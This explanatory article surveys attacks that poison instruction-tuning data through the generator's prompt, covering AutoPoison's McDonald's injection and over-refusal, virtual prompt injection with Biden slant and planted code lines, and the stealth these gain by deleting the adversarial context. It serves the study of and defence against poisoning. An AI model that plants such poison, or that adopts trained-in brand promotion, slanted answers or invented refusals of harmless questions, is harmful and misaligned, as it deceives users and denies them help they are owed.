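# Poisoning instruction-tuning data through the generator's prompt

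## Instruction-tuning data written by language models

Poisoning through the generator's prompt is an attack on the data that developers use to train language models. To teach a model to follow instructions, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers, which another language model often writes. An attacker who can insert text into that model's prompt can change its answers. The answers stay fluent and on topic, but they may, for instance, mention a brand the attacker chose or refuse a harmless request. A model trained on enough of these answers can learn to do the same, even though its developer saw nothing wrong in the data.

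### Instruction tuning and its small datasets

A language model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This often takes trillions of tokens and thousands of processors, according to *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023). The resulting model continues a text well and follows requests badly. Instruction tuning is the further training that corrects this. The developer collects *N* pairs, each an instruction *p* with a response *r*, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

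$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} P_\theta(r_i \mid p_i)$$

where $P_\theta(r_i \mid p_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole response after reading the instruction. No term in this expression measures whether a response is true or helpful. If the responses keep recommending one brand of hamburger, training makes the recommendation more likely, in the same way that it makes good grammar more likely.

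Instruction-tuning datasets are tiny compared with the pre-training corpus. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* cites good results from around 10,000 conversations. The usual explanation is that the model has already learned the language and most of the knowledge in pre-training, so tuning only has to teach it how to answer. Instruction-tuned models also apply what they learn to tasks absent from the tuning data, so a developer does not need examples of every task. Both facts lower the cost of instruction tuning, but they also help an attacker. A modest number of bad examples is a noticeable share of a small dataset, and those examples can affect the model's behavior well beyond the tasks in which they appear.

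### How an oracle model fills a dataset

People can write the responses. Databricks, a software company, published 15,011 human-written examples. But writing them is slow, and in 2023 many researchers used language models instead, often with Self-Instruct, a method in which a model invents new tasks from a few human-written ones.

The GPT-4-LLM dataset was made with the simplest form of this procedure. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) took 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a Stanford dataset whose answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They discarded those answers, put each instruction into a short fixed template, sent it to the newer GPT-4 and stored its single answer. Then they trained LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the new pairs.

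The comparison model was Alpaca, which was trained on the same instructions and schedule but with GPT-3.5's answers. Crowd workers compared the two models on 252 test instructions. On helpfulness, the model trained on GPT-4's answers won 54% of the votes and Alpaca won 20%. On honesty and harmlessness, ties were the most common result, and Alpaca was slightly ahead. The two models differed mainly in who had written their training responses, and human judges noticed the effect. A poisoner also relies on changing a model's behavior through the responses it is trained on.

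Here, the oracle model is the model that writes the responses, and the generation prompt is all the text it is given: the instruction, any examples and any source text. For GPT-4-LLM, the generation prompt was little more than the instruction, but other pipelines include far more. A developer who downloads a finished dataset receives instructions and responses, which don't prove what else the generation prompt contained.

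### How much developers rely on synthetic data

Synthetic data, meaning data that models write, has since spread far beyond academic projects. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in almost every stage of development, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. One of the instruction datasets the paper analyses, Tulu 3, has 939,343 queries, about eighteen times as many as GPT-4-LLM. The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) calls synthetic data a central ingredient of model training. Developers use it partly because human-written text is scarce, and the textbook cites a projection that they will exhaust the public stock around 2028.

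The large developers confirm that they train on synthetic data but do not say how much. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported training on synthetic text and images, some of them from Anthropic models that are not on the market. It put the total amount of text above 10 trillion tokens and gave no figure for the synthetic part. On its transparency pages, Anthropic (2026) also lists data from other models among the sources for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which it released in September and October 2026. The business news site PYMNTS compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures under a California law and found that both companies listed synthetic data as a category without naming any dataset.

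In the most extreme case, a model learns only from synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, an open and fully synthetic corpus, and uses it to replace the usual sequence of pre-training and tuning with a single stage. A model of 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH answers questions straight away, while the same model pre-trained on web text gives no valid answers until it is trained further. This shows that a developer can already leave all of a small model's training text to a generator, though it does not show that the largest models could do without human text.

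### The vocabulary of poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker adds to or alters a training set so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The victim trains the model using their own code and machines. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish this from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. They wrote the review partly because researchers had been using terms such as "poisoning" to mean different things.

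Many attacks use a trigger, a word, phrase or topic in the input that switches the planted behaviour on. Early attacks on language models used rare strings such as "cf", and later ones used sentence structure or a subject like politics. A trigger helps hide the attack, since the model behaves normally without it. Other attacks have no trigger, so the planted behaviour may appear in answers to ordinary questions. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour.

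The poison ratio is the share of training examples that are poisoned. At a ratio of 1%, a dataset the size of GPT-4-LLM would contain 520 poisoned examples. Papers sometimes report the count and sometimes the ratio, which can give very different impressions of the same experiment.

The meaning of "clean-label" loosened when the term was extended from classifiers to chatbots. A poisoned example for a classifier is clean-label if a human checker would agree with the category attached to it. An open-ended question has no single correct answer to check against, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* applies the term to any poisoned response that is meaningful, grammatical and still responds to its instruction. By this standard, a paragraph of sound dietary advice that names a burger chain halfway through is clean-label even though it advertises the chain.

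### Where the attacker stands

Attacks on model-written data differ most in the point at which the attacker gets in. The table sets out three positions.

| What the attacker does | What the attacker controls | What the victim sees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the oracle model and publishes the data | The generation prompt, and the choice of which pairs to poison | A finished dataset of ordinary instructions with fluent answers |
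| Plants text that someone else's generator will read | A seed task or a source document, but not the oracle model or its settings | Their own pipeline, with the planted text somewhere among its inputs |
| Poisons the upstream model | Part of the training data of a model that will later serve as an oracle | Their own clean queries, and the answers that come back |

An attacker who runs the oracle model has the most freedom. The oracle can be an uncompromised commercial model, because the malicious instructions are in the prompt, which the attacker deletes before publishing the data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* assumes this kind of attacker, who can place some data in the victim's training set but cannot see the victim's model or interfere with its training. The attacker must still get someone to use the data. Developers do use datasets from strangers, and Fendley and colleagues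 count over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

An attacker who plants text loses most of that control, because the victim runs the generator and the attacker can only leave text where the generator will read it, such as in a seed task (a human-written example from which a pipeline generates further tasks) or on a web page. This attack is possible partly because of efforts to improve data quality. Models writing from memory repeat themselves and make things up, so, as van Duijn and colleagues recount, later pipelines base their output on real documents. *It's All Training* names Wikipedia and Wikidata as established components of such pipelines. Using these documents makes the data more accurate but also brings outsiders' writing into the generation prompt.

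The closest current measurements come from tests of AI agents, which read emails and web pages while they work and can encounter hidden instructions there. Anthropic gave attackers 15 tries at each model on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American AI institutes. The attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% against the larger Opus 5.5. These results are encouraging but apply only partly to data generation, because the benchmark tests whether a model obeys a hidden command, and a planted document may poison the data without one. If a pipeline asks for questions and answers about a slanted article, an oracle model that does its job well will reproduce the slant.

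An attacker can poison instruction-tuning data indirectly by poisoning the model that will write it. Liang and colleagues describe two maintainers, A and B, who may be the same organisation. A trains a model on a corpus that contains poison, and B later uses that model to write training data. B gathers clean queries from public datasets, real users or paid workers. The oracle model is therefore compromised and the generation prompt is innocent, the reverse of the case in which the attacker gives a malicious prompt to a sound oracle. The attacker doesn't control B's queries, so the planted behaviour enters the new dataset only if those queries happen to bring it out. B, however, has little to inspect. van Duijn and colleagues consider the danger greatest when the model writing the data belongs to a third party that does not reveal how it was trained, and they note that synthetic datasets are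 usually too large to audit in full.

### A hundred bad examples

In an influential early experiment, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who submits examples directly to the open collections that developers train on, with no oracle model involved. The attacker's goal was to make a model mishandle any input containing a chosen phrase, and the experiment used "James Bond" as the example.

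"Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning" trained T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of sentiment and toxicity judgements, five of which contained poison examples. It then tested the models on thirteen other classification tasks, using negative text that mentioned James Bond, and measured how often they called it positive. With 100 poison examples that paired hostile text with a "positive" label, a 3-billion-parameter model got 92.8% of the test items wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer, so a routine test would have missed the problem.

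The paper is mostly remembered for its figure of 100 poisoned examples. The ten datasets contributed about 500 examples each, so 100 was roughly 2% of the training data, which is still a small share for so large an effect. The attack even worked with the phrase "this talentless actor", which the models came to treat as praise despite the negative meaning they had learned in pre-training.

In a more ambitious version, Wan and colleagues spread poisoned examples over a collection of 756 training tasks, including translation and summarising, and set the correct output of each poisoned example to the trigger phrase itself. On held-out tasks, the models failed whenever the phrase appeared, producing outputs that averaged two characters, against 28 for the reference answers. Spreading 756 poisoned examples over 36 tasks reliably cut scores by more than 40 points, while putting the same number into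 two tasks did barely more damage than no poison.

The paper's claim that larger models are easier to poison holds for only one of these experiments. In the sentiment tests, the 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as susceptible as the smallest. When the attack targeted every task at once, the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25 points on average, while the smallest lost 37.

This attack has a weakness, which is that much of the poison is plainly wrong. In one example from the paper, the answer to a question about how often a Warsaw society holds a record prize is "James Bond", and anyone who read that line would notice the error. Wan and colleagues also tried poison with correct labels, choosing texts that were positive, though often only faintly. This worked less well. With 100 examples the error rate was 55.6%, and it took 400 to reach 77.6%.

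Correct labels solve the attacker's problem only for tasks whose answers are labels. A chat assistant learns from whole paragraphs, and a poisoned paragraph has to read like a good answer while also teaching the behavior the attacker wants. Writing hundreds of these by hand would be tedious, but an oracle model can do it well. AutoPoison, the method in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, uses an oracle model to write them.

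## How an added instruction produces a poisoned response

AutoPoison changes one step in making a dataset like GPT-4-LLM. The attacker adds a sentence before an instruction, sends both to the oracle model, and stores the answer with the original instruction alone. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, tested this with two goals: content injection, promoting McDonald's, and over-refusal.

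### From a clean pair to a poisoned one

The attacker begins with a clean training example $(p, r)$, an instruction and its existing response. They put an adversarial context in front of $p$. The result is a longer prompt, $p_{adv}$, which goes to the oracle model $\mathcal{O}$:

$$r_{adv} = \mathcal{O}(p_{adv})$$

The attacker then stores $(p, r_{adv})$. The original instruction is back in its place, the new response has replaced the old one, and the context is gone. (The paper is a little loose with its notation and uses $p_{adv}$ both for the context alone and for the whole modified prompt. Here it means the whole prompt.)

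One of the paper's sample instructions is to check the spelling and grammar of the sentence "He finnished his meal and left the resturant". A clean response corrects the two misspelled words. For content injection, the attacker uses the adversarial context to tell the oracle to mention McDonald's in its answer. A successful $r_{adv}$ still corrects both words but also names McDonald's, perhaps as the restaurant in the sentence. The attacker then pairs this response with the original request, so the dataset shows only a question about spelling and a correct answer that happens to mention McDonald's.

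That example is an easy one, since the sentence is already about a restaurant. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* drew 5,200 instructions at random from GPT-4-LLM, a tenth of the dataset, so the oracle often had to work hamburgers into responses on much less related subjects. Later researchers have been more selective. For *PoisonForge*, a benchmark for poison aimed at a single kind of task, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used only poems and stories. They reasoned that an extra name blends into creative writing but would be conspicuous in a multiple-choice answer or mathematics.

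The over-refusal attack follows the same steps with a different context, an instruction for the oracle to explain why it cannot answer. The oracle then writes a refusal with a reason that fits the question.

For comparison, the researchers also made poisoned responses by hand, without an oracle. For injection, they inserted "at McDonald's" at a random point in the existing response. For refusal, they wrote a stock apology modelled on refusals already in the training data and used it for every instruction.

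### What disappears with the context

The attacker's request appears only in the adversarial context. Once that context is removed, a checker who reads one poisoned pair sees an answer that mentions a famous restaurant, as many unpoisoned answers do. The pattern is visible only across the whole collection, where the same name recurs in answers to unrelated questions. A checker who knew the name could search for it, but the attacker has no reason to reveal it.

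Dropping the context also changes what a model learns from the pair. Training raises the probability of $r_{adv}$ given the text that precedes it. If that text still contained the request to mention McDonald's, the model would mostly learn to follow such requests. Without the request, training can only make the response more likely by making the model more likely to mention McDonald's without being asked.

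An experiment with a different purpose supports this reasoning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with a line in every example telling the assistant that it always speaks Spanish. Without that line at test time, the second model replied in English, though still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the line makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. They also trained a model on a mixture of half Spanish and half French answers, and it answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the line to the Spanish examples, the resulting model answered reliably in French.

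Tan and colleagues were trying to suppress unwanted habits, and writing in Spanish is a much more pervasive trait than mentioning a brand name. Still, their result suggests that leaving the contexts in an AutoPoison dataset would make the poison weaker as well as obvious.

Developers use the same technique legitimately in context distillation, where they train a model to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present so that they don't have to supply it each time. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav et al., 2023) points out that AutoPoison has a similar aim, but with a prompt that the model's owner never chose.

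### Why model-written answers are easy to learn

During instruction tuning, the loss on a response is the sum of $-\log P_\theta(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$ over its tokens, where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $r_t$. A token to which the model already assigns high probability adds almost nothing to this sum and barely changes the model. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* argues that an oracle's answers have low entropy for other language models, meaning that those models can predict them well. Training can therefore raise the probability of a poisoned response without disturbing the rest of the model's behaviour. On this account, most of a poisoned answer adds little to the loss, and the unexpected brand name accounts for a large part of what remains.

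Work on ordinary training data supports the first half of the argument. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) measured how predictable different answers to the same questions were to two small models. For each model, answers written by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 or the other small model were more predictable than human-written ones. The models also tended to learn more from these answers. Mistral-7B solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on 1,000 algebra problems with human solutions, and 30.2% when the solutions came from GPT-4.

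The fuller working in GPT-4's answers does not alone explain the gap. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step. The expanded versions were longer than GPT-4's own answers, but the models trained on them did worse, scoring under 24%.

For each question, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, gathered responses from several sources and kept the one to which the model about to be trained gave the highest probability. Training loss was lower on these responses than on randomly chosen ones, and it was highest on the least probable. Training on the selected responses also gave better results than training on responses from only the strongest model in the pool, by up to 13.8 percentage points. All the new responses in this test came from language models, so "model-written" is too coarse a description, because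 only some oracles will write in a way that suits a particular victim.

None of this work involved poison, and AutoPoison's own comparison cannot settle the question because its hand-made injections were also mostly model-written, consisting of GPT-4's answers with two words added. If oracle-written injections work better than those, the reason may be how well the brand name fits the surrounding text rather than who wrote that text.

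### How the poisoned text measures up

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* scored the poisoned data on three automatic measures. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, in this case Vicuna-7B. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Fluent text usually has lower perplexity, but a fluent falsehood or a stock phrase can also have very low perplexity.

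Coherence measures whether a response is about the same thing as its instruction. An embedding model turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Texts on the same subject score close to 1 and unrelated texts close to 0.

MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) compares two whole collections of text. It clusters the texts by their embeddings and measures how similarly the two collections are distributed across the clusters. Here the second collection was the original responses, so the clean data scores a perfect 1.00 by construction.

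| | Perplexity (lower is more predictable) | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Injection, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Injection, hand-made | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Refusal, hand-made | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Inserting two words at random into a good paragraph almost doubles its perplexity, while the oracle's injections keep perplexity within one point of the clean data. The oracle's refusals have even lower perplexity than the clean answers, presumably because refusals are formulaic.

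The hand-made injections score better than AutoPoison on the other two measures, with a coherence of 0.58 against 0.51 and a MAUVE score of 0.96 against 0.80. The paper attributes the coherence result to the small size of the edit, which leaves nearly all of the original answer intact. The same explanation fits MAUVE. But the paper does not separate the effect of the advertising from the effect of changing models, since GPT-4 wrote the original responses and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the poisoned ones. Some of the drop in MAUVE might appear even if GPT-3.5-turbo had answered the same instructions without advertising. The comparison does not include scores for such answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

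The hand-made refusals fail on all three measures. Their coherence is only 0.04 because the same sentence is repeated under every instruction and bears no relation to any of them. The oracle's refusals mention the subject of the question while declining to answer it, which is enough to give them a coherence of 0.59, nearly that of real answers. They do badly only on MAUVE, because a collection of only refusals does not resemble a collection of answers, however well each refusal is written.

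None of the three measures covers whether a response is useful to the person asking, so the researchers had two language models judge this. The models rated the oracle's answers to questions from MT-Bench, a standard chatbot test, rather than the 5,200 training examples, so the scores are for the same kind of poison on different questions.

| Answers | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-3.5-turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
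| Clean | 8.07 | 8.93 |
| Content injection | 7.95 | 8.29 |
| Over-refusal | 4.36 | 6.71 |

GPT-4 deducted only 0.12 points for an unrequested mention of McDonald's, but 3.71 points for a refusal. Scores among the clean answers had a standard deviation of 3.09, so nobody could identify an injected answer by its score. Fluency therefore hides an injection much better than it hides a refusal, because an answer containing an advertisement still answers the question, while a polite refusal to explain something harmless is useless to the reader.

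The paper nevertheless considers the refusals stealthy, because they would be scattered among far more clean examples, whose scores vary considerably. This is reasonable for a single example, since a low score doesn't prove that it is poisoned and real datasets contain legitimate refusals. But a developer can discard low-scoring examples without proof, which would remove many of the poisoned refusals along with some clean data.

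### Which models have served as oracles

The default oracle in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI runs on its own servers and can change or restrict. The researchers also tried Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, and its poison had a comparable effect in a content-injection test on one victim model. The attack does not depend on a leading model, and a company that monitors requests to its own service would not see those sent to a downloaded model.

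*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* lists two related limitations: the quality of the poison depends on the oracle's ability, and some responses may not follow the adversarial context. The paper gives no failure rate. If an oracle omits the brand name from some answers, the real poison ratio is lower than the stated one, and the attack is somewhat more potent per poisoned example than the published figures suggest. The oracle can also change between versions. The paper's code repository includes the poisoned examples, which date from April 2023, with a warning that later versions of GPT-3.5-turbo may not reproduce them.

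Researchers have since used newer oracles. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) had the open model Gemma2-27B insert advertisements for an invented company, Gibble, into its answers, while a second model rated how noticeable the bias was. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o similarly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3-12B. GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective dataset for Stalin, one of their four targets, possibly because it refused to play an admirer of his.

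GPT-4.1, the newest of the commercial oracles in these papers, came out in April 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. How often a current model would comply is unknown. The Stalin result suggests that safety training may interfere when the requested attitude is objectionable. Safety training is less likely to block requests to mention a brand. Asking for an answer that mentions a restaurant is ordinary copywriting, and nothing in the request shows that someone will later delete it and present the answer as impartial.

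### Virtual prompt injection

AutoPoison's planted behaviour is meant to appear whatever the topic. People may notice if a model mentions hamburgers in answers about spelling, and an attacker with a political aim would care about only one subject. At about the same time, Yan and colleagues independently developed a version limited to a chosen topic, which they call virtual prompt injection.

The attacker picks a trigger scenario, which is a set of instructions $X_t$ with something in common, such as discussing Joe Biden. They also write a virtual prompt $v$, for instance a request to describe Biden negatively. The poisoned model $M$ should then behave as follows, where $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text:

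$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus v & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the poisoned model answers as if the user had also asked for a negative one. Nobody typed that request at the time, which is why the prompt is called "virtual" and why a monitor would find nothing suspicious in the input.

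Yan and colleagues used much the same procedure as AutoPoison, but first had ChatGPT write new instructions about the chosen topic instead of taking instructions at random. The oracle, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answered each instruction with the virtual prompt attached, and the researchers stored the instruction and answer without that prompt. They then replaced an equal number of clean pairs in Alpaca's training data with the poisoned ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the modified data.

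Fifty-two poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, raised the share of negative answers to questions about Biden from 0% to 40%. The researchers also compared their method with AutoPoison on three topics, using 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data. The table gives the percentage of negative answers.

| Topic | Clean model | AutoPoison | Virtual prompt injection | Oracle given the prompt openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
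| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 10.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoPoison, which was not designed for single topics. Its 520 examples used the same virtual prompt but with random instructions. Presumably few of these concerned Biden, so the oracle would seldom have produced negative responses about him. The results still show that the attack's effect depends heavily on which instructions are poisoned. A control experiment rules out the topic itself as the cause. When the researchers added the same Biden questions with honest answers, only 0.5% of the trained model's answers were negative.

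The last column shows how the oracle responded when it was given the prompt directly, so it is close to a ceiling. The small poisoned model nearly matched the oracle on every topic. A clean Alpaca model with the same prompt in its input gave negative answers about Biden only 11% of the time, less often than the poisoned model did without the prompt. Adding more poisoned data made little further difference. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under, ask for a plain fact and leave no room for a slant.

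Planting code was harder. The trigger scenario was any request for Python code, and the virtual prompt asked for a harmless line that prints a fixed message. At a 1% poison ratio, the line appeared in 39.6% of the model's solutions to a programming test, compared with 95.7% for the oracle, which had the prompt in its input, and 0% for AutoPoison. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line was difficult to learn because it was unrelated to the task and could appear anywhere in the program. A negative tone, by contrast, is part of the answer, and the model has seen many examples of it in pre-training.

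The slant lowers the quality of the answers. On questions about Biden, GPT-4's average rating fell from 7.3 for the clean model's answers to 5.3 for the poisoned model's, while ratings on general instructions hardly changed. Ratings of the oracle's answers fell by about as much when it followed the prompt openly, from 7.8 to 5.7, so the loss seems to come from the bias rather than from poor training. Yan and colleagues read the answers and found the bias hard to spot without consulting outside sources. They also observed that once the virtual prompt is dropped, each poisoned response in the training data answers a request that is no longer there, and they built a filter that uses this mismatch.

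## What models trained on the poisoned data do

Models trained on AutoPoison's data learn both planted behaviors. They mention McDonald's in answers unrelated to food, and they decline questions that a clean model answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* showed this in 2023 on models that are now several generations old. Later experiments support some of its findings and contradict others. They also suggest that the amount of poison matters differently for attacks with and without a trigger.

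### The 2023 tests

The researchers trained three sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each size on GPT-4-LLM's 52,000 examples at poison ratios of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% (520 to 5,200 poisoned examples). The poisoned examples came from a fixed pool of 5,200 instructions, and any instructions in the pool that a run didn't poison stayed in the dataset with their original answers. Every run therefore used the same 52,000 instructions, and only the responses differed.

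Each trained model then answered the instructions in Dolly, the human-written Databricks dataset. Dolly's instructions cover a different mix of tasks from the machine-made ones in the training data, so a behavior that appears on Dolly has spread beyond the kinds of request the model was trained on. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a brand name appeared only where each of its tokens was the most probable choice. A chatbot that samples its words with some randomness, as most do, might mention the brand more or less often than in these tests.

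### A brand name in unrelated answers

The researchers measured content injection by "keyphrase occurrences", the percentage of a model's answers that contain the planted name. An answer counts once, however often it repeats the name, and it counts whether or not the mention is flattering. When asked for an unpopular opinion, one poisoned model said that McDonald's is a terrible fast food chain, and this counts as a success for the attack.

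The keyphrase appeared more often as the poison ratio rose, and the oracle's responses had more effect than the hand-made ones. Larger OPT models were more susceptible than smaller ones. The researchers attributed this to the larger models' better command of language and greater ability to generalise, qualities that also make a model useful.

One poisoned model, asked to name Sweden's most famous companies, wrongly put McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo. Another, asked for its favourite *Calvin and Hobbes* strip, described an apparently made-up one in which Calvin talks Hobbes into a trip to McDonald's. OPT produces much weaker writing than the oracle, GPT-3.5-turbo, and seems to have learned to mention the brand but not to do so truthfully. Automatic measures of fluency barely reflected these problems. At a 10% poison ratio, the answers of the largest OPT model had a perplexity of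 2.78, against 2.55 for the clean model, and their coherence with the instruction fell only from 0.68 to 0.66.

The researchers also tried three other targets: an uncommon restaurant name ("Ristorante Pecorino"), a fictional brand ("Snake Emporium") and a link to a YouTube video. The attack worked with all three, most strongly with the fictional brand. The researchers do not explain why, but perhaps the model had no existing associations with the invented name for the training to overcome. In PoisonForge, however, Sun and colleagues found that planting a fixed word tended to work better with words that are common on the web, such as "birds", than with rarer ones, such as "Guatemala". Each comparison covers only four targets, so neither establishes whether common or rare targets work better.

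The link is the most practical of the four targets for a real attacker, who could use it to send people to a chosen website. It is also a demanding test, because a single wrong character breaks a link and the researchers counted only exact copies. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with 5% poisoned data reproduced the link correctly and gave it a suitable description each time. The model presented the same video as a guide to planning a first date in San Francisco and as a recipe for Chantilly cream, and a user would have to click the link to find out what it really was.

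Of two newer models of similar size, Llama-7B was about as susceptible as the largest OPT model at poisoning ratios up to 5%, while its successor, Llama-2-7B, mentioned McDonald's less often in that range. The researchers concluded that more recent models are more robust, but one model is weak evidence for a trend, and later work on other attacks does not support that trend.

### Refusals that give a reason

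Over-refusal is harder to count, because a model may apologise for being unable to help and then answer the question anyway. The attacker also wants refusals to sound plausible, so that users do not suspect a fault. The researchers therefore counted "informative refusals", in which the model declines the request and gives a reason.

The researchers first kept only the answers that contained the phrase "as an AI", which appears in every refusal in the clean training data. GPT-3.5-turbo then sorted these answers into four categories: a refusal without a reason, a refusal with a reason, a genuine answer, or none of these. The researchers checked several of the classifications by hand and largely agreed with them. This method would have missed any refusal that didn't contain the phrase.

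The oracle-written refusals taught the models to refuse questions and give a reason. Asked which American state produces the most pineapples, a poisoned model replied that it had no access to real-time information on pineapple production, while the clean model answered Hawaii. Asked why the Allies invaded Normandy, the poisoned model replied that it could not go into detail without more context. Neither question was in the training data, so the model had learned to make up an excuse that suited the question rather than repeat a memorised one.

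The hand-made refusals had the opposite effect. As the poison ratio rose, models trained on them produced fewer informative refusals, because they learned to repeat a stock one-sentence apology instead of giving a reason specific to the request. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, since the researchers removed exact copies of the apology before GPT-3.5-turbo judged the rest.

Coherence scores suggest that the models trained on hand-made refusals refused often, despite their low count. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the coherence of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers fell from 0.67 to 0.59 with the hand-made refusals, but only to 0.65 with the oracle's. Repeating a stock sentence unrelated to the question would cause the larger drop. The oracle's advantage is therefore that its refusals are harder to notice, since users may accept an excuse that is relevant to their question but would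 soon notice the same apology given to every question.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to refuse faster than both the smaller and the larger model. So even in the 2023 paper, bigger models were more susceptible to only one of the two attacks.

### The 2026 re-test

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (May 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues surveyed attacks on fine-tuning and re-ran several under common conditions. For AutoPoison, they used two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, all newer than OPT but small and no longer current. They trained each model on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, with 10% poisoned, and tested it on 500 random Alpaca instructions.

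| Model | Answers that mention McDonald's | Ordinary instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.2% | 24.4% |

Both attacks still work, but the refusal attack is stronger than the injection attack. A model that merely copied the poison ratio in its training data would mention McDonald's in about 10% of its answers and refuse about 10% of requests. Every model mentioned McDonald's less often than that, while refusal rates were well above 10%. The weak injection is notable because the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, which should have made the models mention McDonald's more readily than on Dolly.

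Li and colleagues did not report results for clean models. This matters little for injection, since a clean model would seldom mention a hamburger chain. It matters more for refusal, because ordinary instruction data contains some legitimate refusals, and a clean model would presumably also have refused a few of the 500 requests. The poison probably still caused most of the refusals, but the exact share is unknown.

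The training method is one possible reason for the weak injection. Li and colleagues updated all of each model's parameters. Many developers instead use LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in PoisonForge. The planted word appeared in an average of 43.1% of answers with LoRA and 4.7% with full training. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the training in a small part of the model, where a few poisoned examples keep more of their influence. However, their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

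Full training cannot be the whole explanation either, because another attack in the re-test did far better with it, apparently because of its trigger. That attack was virtual prompt injection, Yan and colleagues' method of tying the planted behaviour to a topic. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the planted line of code appeared in 64.5% to 71.5% of answers to requests about Python, and in at most 1.5% of answers to comparable requests about other things.

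The political version of the same attack was meant to make the models negative about Joe Biden, but none of their answers about him were negative and around 70% were positive. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.1, which wrote the poisoned data, gave less hostile answers than the older oracle that Yan and colleagues used. GPT-5.1 also judged the results, and they say it may have had a different standard for what counts as negative. They still treat the result as proof that the attack can steer a model, which is a generous reading because an attacker who wanted to damage Biden's reputation would have improved it.

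A further experiment casts doubt on the finding that oracle-written poison works better than inserted phrases. Li and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 examples in English, Chinese and French and poisoned 200 of them, all in one language. In one version they inserted "at McDonald's" or its Chinese equivalent at random. In the other, GPT-5.1 rewrote the response to include the phrase naturally. The inserted phrases worked better in every case except Llama-3.2-3B with English poison, where the rewritten version succeeded in three answers out of 300 (1.0%) and the inserted version in two (0.7%). The researchers suggest that a phrase that fits its context badly stands out more and is therefore easier to memorise. If so, the attacker faces a trade-off, because making a brand name harder for a human checker to notice also makes it harder for the model to learn. But the English rates were too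 low to overturn the 2023 result.

### Poisoned preference data

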